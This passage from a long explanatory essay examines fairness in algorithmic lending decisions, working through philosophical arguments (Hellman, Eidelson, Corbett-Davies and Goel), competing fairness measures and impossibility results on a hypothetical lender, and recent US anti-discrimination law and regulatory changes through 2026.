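Hellman argues that there is a reason against any action that would compound an earlier injustice. A decision compounds an injustice when the person making it takes the injustice, or its immediate effects, as a reason for the decision, and the decision makes the victim's harm worse. For example, women whose partners abuse them are more likely to die in the coming year, so a life insurer has a sound actuarial reason to charge them more. The higher premium then adds a financial harm to the abuse. Hellman thinks insurers should not charge it. An insurer that refrained alone might lose customers to its rivals, so the law may have to bind all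 insurers. She cites a count of 42 US states that ban at least some insurance discrimination against victims of domestic violence.

The insurer bases its decision on the abuse itself, but Hellman also applies the principle to decisions based on an injustice's effects. An employer compounds the injustice of a candidate's underfunded schooling by rejecting her for lacking skills her school never taught. A lender might replace income with credit history, health and marital status because employers have discriminated against Black applicants. Hellman points out that the same discrimination may have harmed all three, so a model that uses them could compound it too.

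By this reasoning, the lender has some reason not to refuse low savers in B. Refusing them for their low savings keeps them from buying the kind of property that earlier lenders denied their families. Hellman says that a decision-maker needn't be certain that injustice caused the disadvantage, though the reason is weaker when injustice is a less likely explanation. If B would have had 700 high savers with fair access to mortgages, then 400 of its 700 low savers, or 57%, have low savings because of the old refusals, though the lender can't tell which 400.

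It is less clear what the lender should do about it. Hellman treats the duty as a strong reason that other reasons can outweigh, and accepts that it may matter only for people who fall slightly short of a cutoff. Nobody in the example falls slightly short, since the best applicants after the high savers have a 50% chance of repaying. Her argument explains why the lender should be uneasy about refusing them, but it doesn't show that the lender should approve their loans.

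### Eidelson's objections

Eidelson (2021), in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, also thinks that decisions based on accurate predictions can be wrong, but rejects Hellman's account of why. He traces the appeal of her examples to two other concerns. First, the insurer makes life harder for someone who is already badly off through no fault of her own, which would be equally true if illness had caused her troubles. Second, by pricing abuse like any other risk, the insurer seems to accept it. Apart from these concerns, Eidelson sees nothing wrong with using the effects of an injustice.

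The second concern weakens when a feature would be equally useful in a just world. Eidelson imagines a state that gives prisoners a personality test before deciding on early release. One prisoner does badly because he was abused as a child. The state cares only about how violent he is likely to be, and Eidelson thinks it owes him the same as any other prisoner who is equally dangerous, equally badly off and no more to blame for it. Savings are like the test because they would help predict repayment even if nobody had ever refused B a mortgage. Hellman has replied that she still sees a wrong in such cases, and that their intuitions may differ. *Using (Un)Fair Algorithms in an Unjust World* also attributes part of the appeal of Hellman's duty to a separate duty of proportionality, and argues that algorithm-assisted decisions rarely conflict with some versions of Hellman's duty.

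The dispute matters for the 300 low savers in A, who are as poor as the low savers in B and as likely to repay. A lender concerned only for the badly off would treat all 1,000 low savers alike. If it gave 200 of them loans by lottery, about 60 of the loans would go to members of A. A lender following Hellman's duty would favor the low savers in B, provided that no injustice explains the low savings in A.

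Eidelson himself objects to what he calls patterned inequality. When poverty follows race or sex, employers and lenders use those traits to guess people's prospects. People who expect rejection have less reason to invest in themselves, which makes the guesses more accurate. Segregation concentrates the damage, and stigma reduces outsiders' sympathy. Allocating jobs and loans by accurate prediction keeps the pattern going. This argument concerns future effects, so it would be just as strong if the pattern had arisen innocently, and the lender wouldn't need to prove what happened to B's grandparents.

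Even a lender with perfect foresight would reproduce the pattern, approving 780 people in A and 620 in B. Real predictions make it worse because, as Eidelson argues, members of a disadvantaged group who would succeed tend to look less promising beforehand. In the example, B has 44% of the people who would repay but gets 30% of the loans.

The same argument can count against lending more. Eidelson describes a bank that could relax its mortgage criteria to reach more Black applicants, many of whom would then default and face foreclosure or bankruptcy. If the net effect set back efforts against patterned inequality, he would favor the original criteria despite the larger disparity. His view therefore depends on how loans affect borrowers, which fairness measures do not measure.

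### The case for judging individual risk

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, recommend estimating each person's risk as accurately as possible and, in most cases, holding everyone to the same cutoff. The cutoff follows from the costs. If a repaid loan earns *b* and a default loses *c*, lending to someone whose chance of repaying is *p* pays off on average when *pb* ≥ (1 − *p*)*c*, that is, when

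*p* ≥ *c* ÷ (*b* + *c*).

If a lender loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan, the cutoff is an 80% chance of repayment. The lender then approves every high saver and no low savers, whichever group they belong to.

Corbett-Davies and Goel warn against treating unequal error rates as evidence of discrimination. The lender approves 81% of the people in A who would repay and 44% of those in B, although it applies the same standard to both groups. These rates cover everyone in a group who would repay, including people far from the cutoff, so they depend on how risk varies within the group. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality. To detect a double standard, an investigator has to look at how the lender treats people close to the cutoff.

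Corbett-Davies and Goel's main illustration comes from Broward County, Florida, where police rearrested 21% of Black defendants and 12% of White defendants for violent offenses. Suppose the best policy is to detain anyone with at least a 25% risk of such an offense. To detain equal shares of the Black and White defendants who wouldn't reoffend, a court would need a cutoff of 31% for Black defendants and 17% for White defendants. Corbett-Davies and Goel object that this standard would be too strict for White defendants and too lenient for Black defendants, and that the leniency would harm Black communities if most violence happens within them. A court could also equalize these shares by making its predictions less accurate. In one simulation, the shares became equal once the risk scores for Black defendants were barely better than random.

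Accurate averages don't guarantee fair treatment either. A score is *calibrated* if it means the same chance of the outcome in every group. Suppose the lender ignored savings when scoring B and gave everyone in the group 62%. Every score would still match the repayment rate of the people who had it, yet nobody in B would get a loan. Corbett-Davies and Goel compare this kind of tactic to redlining, and stress that people estimating risk should consider all available information.

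They accept that past discrimination helped produce the differences in reoffending, but think it "misleading" to call an algorithm unfair for identifying them. They think statisticians should estimate risk, and policymakers should decide what to do about it and about the conditions that cause it. They allow exceptions, such as separate lending standards, which they say might improve the distribution of wealth in the long run. That puts them closer to Eidelson than their conclusions suggest, since he too would generally change how people use a prediction rather than distort the prediction itself.

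They argue convincingly that unequal error rates don't prove discrimination, but their case for leaving unequal wealth to policymakers is weaker. A single cutoff does the most good only if a loan is worth the same whoever receives it, and Eidelson's argument gives a reason to doubt that. Leaving the problem to policymakers also does nothing for B's low savers if policymakers don't act.

Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023), in a longer version of the paper, separate decisions on which people broadly agree from those on which they don't. A clinic can offer a diabetes test to everyone who would benefit, so patients aren't competing. A college has limited places, and people disagree about how to weigh academic preparation against diversity. The lender faces the same problem if it has money for only 1,000 loans. Corbett-Davies and colleagues want decision-makers to face such trade-offs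 directly, and worry about laws that would impose a formula. A 2019 Idaho bill, which never passed, would have required tools that assess defendants before trial to have equal error rates across groups.

### What the lender assumes about the two groups

*On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) traces much of the disagreement over fairness measures to unstated assumptions. It distinguishes the qualities a decision should depend on, which nobody can observe directly, from the features an organization records. For example, a college may want determined students but have only their survey answers. One assumption, "what you see is what you get", is that the records closely reflect the true qualities. Another, "we're all equal", is that the true qualities have almost the same distribution in every group, so a large difference between groups in the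 records must be a distortion.

*Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) restates both assumptions in terms of the target. If *Y* is the true outcome, *Y′* the recorded one and *G* the group, the first assumption is that *Y′* = *Y*, and the second is that *Y* is independent of *G*.

Each assumption supports a different type of rule. Friedler and colleagues prove that if the records are accurate, a rule that treats people with similar records similarly will also be fair to people who are truly similar. (A yes-or-no decision can't fully do this, because any cutoff separates two nearly identical people.) A rule that gives groups equal results doesn't discriminate between them if the groups are equal, but if they really differ, it discriminates against the group that is better at the task.

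In the lending example, the records are accurate and show that A repays 78% of the time and B 62%, so the second assumption is false if taken literally. Friedler and colleagues offer another reading, in which the groups differ but a decision-maker should treat them as equal because the differences come from circumstances outside people's control. The mathematics is the same on both readings, but the justification is different. The lender's records can't disprove the claim that B's members shouldn't be disadvantaged by the refused mortgages.

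The choice also depends on what the lender thinks a loan should reward. Friedler and colleagues draw on John Roemer, who argues that people should be held responsible for their efforts and choices but not for the circumstances of their birth. Societies then have to decide at what point in life to equalize opportunities. The distinction between choice and circumstance is hard to apply to lending, because any debt habits people learn in childhood are neither clearly chosen nor clearly imposed.

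*On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) argues that someone can express either assumption through rules about individuals or about groups, so it is a mistake to describe the disagreement as a conflict between fairness to individuals and fairness to groups, as people sometimes do. Calibration, for instance, compares groups but suits a person who takes the records at face value.

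Friedler and colleagues' term "We're All Equal" has a second meaning in *How to be fair?* (Favier, Calders and colleagues, 2024), where it means that people with the same features have the same chance of the good outcome, whatever their group. The lending example meets this second condition, because high savers repay 90% of the time in both groups, but it fails Friedler and colleagues' condition. Favier and colleagues advise builders to say what a fair world would look like and how bias distorted the data before choosing a method. They show that minimizing a fairness measure doesn't always recover the fair world. In the hospital case, for example, equalizing the rates at which Black and White patients entered the program wouldn't have been enough, because the hospital also had to find the right patients.

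### Four measures of one lending rule

The table applies four common measures to the lender's present rule, and to an imaginary lender that knows exactly who will repay.

| Measure, and what it requires to be equal | High savers only: A | High savers only: B | Perfect foresight: A | Perfect foresight: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity: share of applicants approved | 70% | 30% | 78% | 62% |
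| Equal opportunity: share of eventual repayers approved | 81% | 44% | 100% | 100% |
| Equal false positive rates: share of eventual defaulters approved | 32% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Predictive parity: share of approved borrowers who repay | 90% | 90% | 100% | 100% |

The present rule treats the groups identically by the last measure and favors A by the second. The third measure can mislead because a high false positive rate here means that the lender gives more of A's bad risks a chance, while in a criminal court it means that more harmless people go to jail.

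*Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, classifies fairness measures by how they treat existing inequality. According to a summary by HeiCAD, a research center at the university in Düsseldorf, a model that predicted every label correctly would always satisfy a *bias-preserving* measure but might not satisfy a *bias-transforming* one. The perfect lender in the perfect-foresight columns satisfies equal opportunity, equal false positive rates and predictive parity, so these measures are bias-preserving. Demographic parity is bias-transforming because it requires equal approval rates, and the same lender approves 78% of A and 62% of B. Wachter and colleagues recommend bias-transforming measures to achieve substantive equality, which they take to be the aim of European non-discrimination law.

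Their distinction helps a lender see what it accepts when it picks a measure. If it picks equal opportunity, it accepts the recorded repayment gap as a legitimate reason for unequal lending. But even a bias-preserving measure like this one can require large changes when predictions are poor. To satisfy equal opportunity with 1,000 loans, the lender would have to move 190 of them from A to B, almost as many as the 200 for demographic parity. The difference between these two numbers would grow as the lender's predictions improved.

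### Why no lender can satisfy all the measures

In 2016, ProPublica found that COMPAS, the risk tool in the Loomis case, had a higher false positive rate for Black defendants in Broward County than for White ones. The tool's developers replied that its predictions were equally reliable for both groups. Both claims were true. As Corbett-Davies and Goel recount, the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed in 2017 that such conflicts are unavoidable when base rates differ between groups.

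The lending example shows why. For one group, let *p* be the base rate of repayment, *T* the share of repayers approved, *F* the share of defaulters approved, and *V* the share of approved borrowers who repay. Out of *N* applicants, the lender approves *TpN* people who repay and *F*(1 − *p*)*N* who default. Among approved borrowers, the ratio of defaulters to repayers is therefore

(1 − *V*) ÷ *V* = *F*(1 − *p*) ÷ (*Tp*),

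which rearranges to

*F* = *T* × *p* ÷ (1 − *p*) × (1 − *V*) ÷ *V*.

The term *p* ÷ (1 − *p*) is the number of repayers for each defaulter, which is 3.55 in A and 1.63 in B. With *V* at 90%, the formula gives 0.81 × 3.55 × 0.11 = 32% for A and 0.44 × 1.63 × 0.11 = 8% for B, as in the table. If the lender equalized both *T* and *V*, A's false positive rate would still be 2.2 times B's. The false positive rates could also be equal only if the groups had the same base rate, the lender's borrowers never defaulted, or the lender approved none of the people who would repay.

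Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result for scores, before anyone sets a cutoff. Their three conditions are that scores are calibrated, that the average score of people who would repay is the same in each group, and that the average score of people who would default is also the same in each group. The lender's scores meet only the first condition. Repayers average 82% in A and 67% in B, and defaulters average 63% in A and 53% in B.

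The reason takes one line of algebra. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so if *x* is the average for repayers and *y* for defaulters,

*px* + (1 − *p*)*y* = *p*.

The same *x* and *y* can satisfy this equation for two different values of *p* only if *x* is 1 and *y* is 0, which means perfect prediction.

These proofs show that a builder has to choose between measures of fairness, but they don't settle which one to use. Corbett-Davies and Goel are untroubled by the proofs because they consider most of the conflicting measures poor definitions of fairness. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) favors calibration over equal false positive rates. It argues that miscalibrated scores reliably lead to unjustified differences in treatment, while moving a cutoff away from the point that minimizes the harm from errors can only add to that harm. Causal measures such as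 counterfactual fairness also require a choice, because the builder has to decide which causal paths to accept.

### Who gains and who loses

The lender can compare rules while keeping the total at 1,000 loans. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017) proves that the best rule under demographic parity approves the same share of each group, starting with the top-ranked applicants. In the example, the lender approves half of each group, high savers first. Under the other rules, the lender also starts with high savers, then moves loans from A to B until the chosen measure is equal for both groups. In the last row, a repaid loan earns 1 unit and a default loses 4.

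| | High savers only | Equal false positive rates | Equal opportunity | Demographic parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans to A and B | 700 and 300 | 565 and 435 | 510 and 490 | 500 and 500 |
| Loans repaid | 900 | 846 | 824 | 820 |
| Approved borrowers who repay, A and B | 90% and 90% | 90% and 78% | 90% and 74% | 90% and 74% |
| Repayers approved, A and B | 81% and 44% | 65% and 54% | 59% and 59% | 58% and 60% |
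| Defaulters approved, A and B | 32% and 8% | 26% and 26% | 23% and 33% | 23% and 34% |
| Lender's profit | 500 | 230 | 120 | 100 |

Demographic parity moves 200 loans from high savers in A, 180 of whom would have repaid, to low savers in B, 100 of whom repay. This cuts the lender's profit by four fifths. The 300 low savers in A are still refused loans, although they are as likely to repay as the low savers in B who were approved, and the other 500 low savers in B are also refused.

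If the total were not held at 1,000, a lender that cared only about profit would satisfy demographic parity by approving only 300 high savers from each group. It would earn 300 units instead of 100, but 400 people in A would lose their loans without anyone in B gaining one. Equal opportunity has the same weakness, since the lender could meet it by cutting A's loans to about 377. A regulator or manager who wants B to get more loans should therefore set a target for the number of loans as well as for the gap.

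*Equalized odds* is stricter and produces odder results. It requires both equal opportunity and equal false positive rates. With 1,000 loans, the lender does best by approving about 479 high savers and 42 low savers in A, and 300 high savers and 179 low savers in B. About 812 of these borrowers repay. It's hard to think of a moral view that supports turning away the other 221 high savers in A while lending to 42 low savers in the same group, purely to raise the share of A's defaulters who get loans to B's level.

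Each of the simpler rules has a defense. Lending only to high savers follows from the position of Corbett-Davies and Goel, or from taking the records at face value. Eidelson's argument would also support it if the 100 defaults among B's new borrowers harmed B more than the 100 repaid loans helped. If they harmed B less, his argument would favor moving loans toward B. The second reading of "we're all equal" would also favor this, to the point of demographic parity.

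Equal opportunity suits someone who thinks repayment is a fair basis for lending, but objects that savings identify A's good borrowers better than B's. However, the lender can't tell which of B's low savers would repay. It can only lend to some of them, so half of the extra loans go to people who default, and most of the repayers it overlooked still get nothing. Hellman's duty supports lending somewhat more to B, but doesn't specify how many loans to make. Someone concerned for the badly off in either group would give some of the loans to A's low savers, which would satisfy none of these measures exactly.

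Someone who wants more loans for B can also skip the measures and decide how many extra defaults to accept for each loan moved. Moving a loan from a high saver in A to a low saver in B adds 0.4 defaults on average, or two for every five loans. If a lender would accept that increase, it should keep going past 200 loans; otherwise it shouldn't move any. The acceptable number of extra defaults is easier to argue about than whether a 1-point or a 15-point difference in some rate is fair.

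### Reducing the disparity without moving loans

Cooper and Abrams (2021), in *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research*, object to the common description of such results as a trade-off between fairness and accuracy. Researchers write about the "cost of fairness" but rarely about the cost of accuracy, so only fairness has to be justified. These researchers also measure accuracy against labels that may record past discrimination. This second objection doesn't apply here, because the lender's labels are right and the 80 extra defaults are real. With faulty labels, part of the apparent loss might not be real. Liao and Naghizadeh found that a firm with biased data sometimes did better in reality when it followed a fairness rule than when it maximized its expected profit.

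Cooper and Abrams also complain that the language of trade-offs hides cases in which accuracy and fairness go together, as they can in the example. Perfect foresight would cut the 40-point gap in approvals to 16 points, and better information can achieve part of that reduction. Suppose rent records split the low savers in each group into two halves, one that repays 85% of the time and one that repays 15%. With its cutoff at 80% and enough money to lend, the lender would approve 850 people in A and 650 in B, reducing the gap to 20 points. It would approve 97% of A's repayers and 92% of B's, and its profit would rise from 500 to 625 without any high saver losing a loan.

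Few real features are that informative. Corbett-Davies and Goel note that a short list of features often provides most of a model's predictive power, so adding more may help little. Cooper and Abrams question the assumption that gathering more data about marginalized people is a reasonable remedy. Hellman suspects that discrimination also affects people's ability to pay rent regularly. Still, better information is the only one of these changes that gives B more loans without giving A fewer.

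The lender may not look for better data unprompted. In Liao and Naghizadeh's model, a firm that sets a separate cutoff for each group and follows no fairness rule can make errors about group B without affecting its decisions about group A. If B is small, the firm has little reason to pay for better data about it. A fairness rule links the two cutoffs, so errors in B's data also distort decisions about A, and the firm has more to gain from correcting them.

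## What the law allows a builder to do

The cheapest way for the lender to equalize approval rates is to approve the top half of each group. In the United States this would almost certainly be illegal, because the lender would hold members of A to a higher standard because of their group. Treating people differently because of a protected attribute is called *disparate treatment*. American law also recognizes *disparate impact*, in which a neutral rule burdens a protected group without sufficient justification. B's rejected applicants might challenge the lender's present rule on this ground, since it approves 70% of A and 30% of B.

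A lender risks a disparate-impact claim if it ignores a gap in outcomes between groups, and a disparate-treatment claim if it uses people's group membership to close that gap. Since 2025 the US federal government has been trying to end disparate-impact claims, while many states and the European Union have kept them or their equivalent.

### Using the attribute, or a proxy chosen on purpose

The most relevant federal statutes are Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers employment; the Fair Housing Act of 1968, which covers housing and mortgages; and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 (ECOA), which covers all types of credit. All three forbid disparate treatment, and federal agencies still enforce such bans. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office (2026) cites two settlements. In 2023, iTutorGroup paid $365,000 after its software screened out older job applicants,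 and in February 2026, the Justice Department settled with a company whose AI-generated job advertisements excluded American workers.

Accurate statistics don't excuse disparate treatment. In *City of Los Angeles v. Manhart* (1978), the Supreme Court ruled that an employer could not make women pay more than men into a pension fund, even though women as a group live longer and draw more from it. So even if B's high savers really repaid only 81% of the time, the lender could not rate them lower for belonging to B.

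A lender also cannot get around the ban by choosing a proxy. The Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), which advises federal agencies on the law, reads ECOA narrowly, but its *Whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act Creates Disparate-Impact Liability* (2026) accepts that choosing a neutral trait because it correlates with a protected one is intentional discrimination. One of its examples is gray hair as a proxy for age. A lender that put the district into its model because B lives there would be liable. If a learning algorithm found the district by itself, nobody at the lender chose it for that reason, but residents still lose the same 7.5 points.

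*Antidiscrimination Law in an AI-Pervaded World* (Banks, Charles and colleagues, 2026) argues that a test of intent becomes unworkable for such systems, and that disparate impact is the main legal tool that can apply to them.

### The three steps of a disparate-impact claim

The doctrine began with a case about historical bias. Duke Power, a North Carolina electricity company, required a high school diploma or a passing score on a general intelligence test for some jobs, although neither was significantly related to job performance. In 1960, 34% of White men in the state had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men, who had attended segregated and inferior schools. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court held that Title VII forbade the requirements whether or not the company meant to discriminate.

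The Court made such claims harder to win in 1989, in *Wards Cove v. Atonio*, and Congress responded by writing the doctrine into Title VII in the Civil Rights Act of 1991. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) sets out the steps that a claim now follows:

1. The worker shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
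3. The worker can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt a less discriminatory alternative, meaning another practice that serves the purpose equally well with a smaller impact.

If a court applied these steps to the lender, an applicant from B would easily meet the first. Employment regulators have long treated a group's selection rate as a warning sign if it is below four fifths of the highest group's rate, and B's is 43% of A's. At the second step, the lender would answer, correctly, that savings predict repayment in the same way in both groups, so it would probably succeed. At the third, the applicant could propose adding rent records, if they narrowed the gap and raised profit as in the earlier variant. The applicant couldn't propose demographic parity, because it would cost the lender most of its profit and require disparate treatment.

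Banks and colleagues explain why this framework has difficulty with accurate data. In the civil rights era, barriers to opportunity tended to cause errors as well as disparities. Duke Power's diploma rule shut out Black workers who could have done the job, so abolishing it made hiring both fairer and more accurate. But a model trained on accurate records of an unequal world can produce a disparity because it is accurate. Accuracy is then the defense at the second step, so the claimant's case depends on the third.

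The defense is much weaker if the target is wrong. In the hospital case, a claimant could reply that the software accurately predicted the wrong thing. Tracing a disparity to its source therefore also helps decide the legal case.

Banks and colleagues also argue that the doctrine offers little guidance on which disparity should count when fairness measures conflict. They add that models can sort people into groups that no statute names, such as users of a particular web browser. Some of these groups will correlate closely with race, but a group that doesn't may have no legal claim, however badly the model treats its members.

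### The 1991 ban on adjusting test scores

The 1991 Act also limits the remedies by forbidding employers to adjust employment test scores, use different cutoffs or otherwise alter the results on the basis of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. Congress was reacting to "race norming", in which public employment offices reported applicants' scores on an aptitude test as percentiles within their own racial group. The NFL's race norms used similar arithmetic, but the employment offices' version helped Black applicants.

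For hiring tests, the ban rules out taking the top half of each group. The ban doesn't apply to loans, but ECOA's ban on disparate treatment leads to much the same result. It is less clear whether scoring a résumé with a model counts as a "test", or whether changing a model before it has scored anyone counts as altering the results.

### Whether correcting a model is itself discrimination

A builder can also change a model to narrow a gap without setting separate cutoffs. Much of the debate over whether that is lawful centers on *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven, Connecticut, gave firefighters an exam for promotions, and White candidates did better than Black ones. The city feared a disparate-impact suit, so it discarded the results and promoted nobody. White firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter sued, and the Supreme Court held that the city had committed disparate treatment. To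 discard the results lawfully, the city would have needed a "strong basis in evidence" that keeping them would make it liable for disparate impact.

Daniel Ho and Alice Xiang concluded in *Affirmative Algorithms* (2020) that courts would probably treat most fairness methods as affirmative action. A government that uses race for affirmative action faces *strict scrutiny*, which means it must show a compelling reason and use race no more than that reason requires. Ho and Xiang looked for a defense in public contracting cases, where courts let a government favor minority-owned firms to make up for measurable discrimination in which it had taken part. If a court applied the same reasoning to the lender, the lender could correct only the part of the savings gap that its own refusals had caused. Because many lenders refused B's families, this lender's part might be small and very hard to prove.

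Kim (2022) argues in *Race-Aware Algorithms* that correcting a model for bias should not be presumed to be discrimination that needs a justification. Builders choose a target, a dataset and a set of features, and different choices can yield models that perform equally well but give different results for individuals. Because no single correct model exists before the builder considers race, a person whom an earlier draft would have approved but the final model rejects hasn't lost anything they were entitled to. Kim also points out that courts accept some race-conscious acts, such as an employer's efforts to attract a more diverse pool of applicants. On this view, repairing poor data or reconsidering the target needs no special justification. Some other methods are probably illegal, and others fall into a gray area.

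*Ricci* might not prevent this. Banks and colleagues note that courts might limit the ruling to circumstances like those of the firefighters, who had spent months preparing for an exam that the city then disregarded. Applicants who have not yet been scored have less reason to complain.

Kim's argument is strongest for repairs that a builder should make regardless of who benefits, such as correcting B's misfiled repayments. It is weaker when a builder knowingly gives up accuracy to move approvals between groups, because the more accurate model is then an obvious baseline. High savers in A can point to loans they would have received under that model.

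Since Kim wrote, the Court has become less tolerant of race-conscious policies. In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), it applied strict scrutiny to end race-conscious admissions at public and private universities. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), it confirmed that members of a majority group need no extra proof to sue for disparate treatment under Title VII. *Louisiana v. Callais* (April 2026) concerned a second majority-Black congressional district, which Louisiana had drawn after lower courts found that a map with only one probably diluted Black votes. Congress had amended the Voting Rights Act in 1982 to let voters win by showing a discriminatory result, but the Court now read the Act to require circumstances that strongly suggest intentional discrimination. Justice Elena Kagan said in dissent that the majority had turned a test of effects into a test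 of purpose.

*Callais* does not directly change Title VII or the Fair Housing Act. But Banks and colleagues warn that, under its reasoning, an employer who retrains a screening model on reweighted data to narrow a racial gap could be discriminating. They say the Court may be heading in this direction, which they oppose.

The Office of Legal Counsel has argued that even a race-neutral change is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. The Supreme Court has not held that. The argument is also hard to reconcile with the third step of a disparate-impact claim, where an employer can lose for refusing a less discriminatory alternative. Congress can hardly have meant to punish employers both for refusing such a change and for making it.

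The lender's options carry different risks, depending mainly on when it uses people's group.

| Change | Where group comes in | Risk of a disparate-treatment claim |
|---|---|---|
| Correct B's misfiled repayments | Finding the error | Low |
| Add rent records for everyone | Measuring the effect on each group | Low, unless courts adopt OLC's view of purpose |
| Train with group, then give everyone the average value | Training only | Unsettled |
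| Give B's records different weights in training | Training only | Unsettled, and probably higher since *Callais* |
| Approve the top half of each group | Every decision | Very high |

### The federal retreat from disparate impact

In Executive Order 14281, signed in April 2025, President Trump told agencies to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible", reconsider pending cases, and look for ways to override state protections. A president can decide what agencies enforce, but can't repeal a statute or stop private lawsuits. In *Mobley v. Workday*, for example, a job applicant is suing a maker of screening software.

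In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its regulations under Title VI of the 1964 Act, which covers organizations that receive federal money. Private plaintiffs had been unable to bring disparate-impact claims under Title VI since *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), as Banks and colleagues recount, so enforcement already depended on agencies. The department can no longer bring such claims against police departments and courts that take its grants. The rule cannot affect claims under Title VII or the Fair Housing Act, which rest on separate statutory provisions.

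The change the lender would notice most is to Regulation B, which implements ECOA. Since 1977, the regulation had recognized an "effects test" modeled on *Griggs*, but the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed it in a rule that took effect on July 21, 2026. According to the National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026), neutral criteria now violate the regulation only if they act as proxies designed or applied with the intention of "advantaging or disadvantaging" people. Because this includes "advantaging", a lender that chose criteria in order to help B might also be in breach.

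Courts don't have to accept the CFPB's reading, and the Supreme Court has never decided whether ECOA covers disparate impact. The National Fair Housing Alliance, an advocacy group, sued in May 2026 to have the rule struck down. It didn't ask for a temporary suspension, so the rule took effect while the case was pending.

In June 2026, before the rule took effect, OLC issued two opinions. The one on ECOA, dated June 12, supports the CFPB's position. OLC argues that the statute bans discrimination "on the basis of" or "because of" an attribute, that these phrases describe intent, and that the statute has no phrase about results. Title VII, by contrast, also covers practices that "otherwise adversely affect" a worker's status. The National Consumer Law Center replies that Congress modeled ECOA on *Griggs* and has amended the law without changing 50 years of consistent interpretation. The Center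 has the better argument from history, but the present Supreme Court would probably give more weight to the text, where OLC's argument is stronger. However, OLC itself advised in 2018 that the opposite reading was reasonable.

Applicants' legal options therefore depend heavily on the type of loan. In *Texas Department of Housing v. Inclusive Communities* (2015), the Court held that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate-impact claims if the claimant can trace the disparity to a specific policy. The federal housing department proposed in January 2026 to repeal its own disparate-impact regulation, but it can't undo the ruling. B's applicants can still sue under the Act if the lender makes mortgages, but they may have to rely on state law if it makes car loans.

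The other opinion, dated June 9, concerns Title VII. The Office of Legal Counsel says in it that the employment regulator's guidelines are unconstitutional because they push employers to make decisions based on race. The opinion would keep disparate impact only as a way to detect hidden discriminatory intent, and it interprets each of the three steps in the employer's favor. Under its interpretation, a claimant must prove that the specific practice caused the disparity. The employer need only show that the practice is a rational way to serve a valid business purpose, and tests and background checks count as job-related unless someone proves otherwise. Any alternative must work equally well, with its cost taken into account.

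Almost any predictive model would pass the middle test, because models are built to predict something useful. This test is also where OLC's reading departs furthest from the statute. Congress said in 1991 that it was restoring "business necessity" as the Court had understood it before *Wards Cove*, but OLC's version requires little more than convenience. OLC's requirements about causes and alternatives are closer to what the Court has said.

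The opinion guides federal agencies but does not bind courts. The National Women's Law Center's *OLC EEOC Opinion Explainer* (2026) says the opinion can't create new law or change the law that upholds disparate-impact liability. Employers can still lose disparate-impact cases, though the government is now less likely to bring them.

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, is withdrawing its older guidance as well. It planned to rescind parts of the 1978 guidelines on how employers should validate tests, with a final rule projected for November 2026, according to the law firm Ogletree (2026). It has also rescinded its 1979 guidelines on voluntary affirmative action. Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026) warns that employers can no longer defend themselves by saying they relied on those guidelines in good faith. In July, according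 to Bricker Graydon's *EEOC Votes To Rescind Data Reporting Requirements* (2026), the commission proposed to stop collecting employers' annual figures on the race and sex of their workers, which would leave outsiders with less data to check.

On August 7, 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, announced that it would stop bringing disparate-impact claims. Its *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and "Unfair Discrimination" Claims* also calls methods that estimate race from surnames and addresses "dodgy", although an analyst can often put limits on their errors. The statement is not binding and does not override state law, and the agency says it will still pursue intentional discrimination in lending.

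### Whether a fairness correction can deceive customers

The FTC has also suggested that correcting a model could be illegal for reasons unrelated to discrimination. On July 1, 2026, it proposed a policy statement on the "suppression of accuracy" in AI. A December 2025 executive order had directed the agency to explain how federal law applies to state laws that require companies to alter a model's "truthful outputs".

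Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) describes the FTC's argument that AI companies lead customers to expect the most accurate output the technology allows. A company that secretly steers its system toward another goal deceives them, even if it does so to comply with a state law. One of the FTC's examples is a developer who trains a model to correct what the developer sees as "historical injustices" in the facts. Under the proposal, a model's ordinary mistakes don't count as deception, and a company can protect itself with prominent disclosure. The FTC adds that a state law is invalid to the extent it requires companies to deceive people, and it names Colorado's law as a concern.

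Twenty-one attorneys general, led by Massachusetts, asked the FTC to drop the proposal. They argue that no model's output is neutral to begin with, because developers choose the training data and then adjust the results. They say that companies already stop their models from helping people build weapons, which nobody calls deception, and that customers expect the products they buy to comply with the law. The attorneys general also say that only Congress or the courts can decide that a federal statute overrides state law.

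Both sides overstate their case about accuracy, because adjusting a model can lower its accuracy or raise it. Moving loans from A's high savers to B's low savers would cause more defaults, although the attorneys general say that adjusting a model to meet legal duties doesn't make it less accurate. If B's branch has misfiled repayments, correcting the labels brings the model closer to the truth, although the FTC treats a correction as a departure from it. The FTC's point about honesty is sound when a vendor gives up accuracy to equalize approvals and still sells the model as the most accurate available. The vendor can fix that by disclosing the change, and would then be obeying both the state and federal governments, which weakens the argument for overriding state law.

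The FTC took comments until July 31, 2026, and appears not to have adopted a final version since.

### State law

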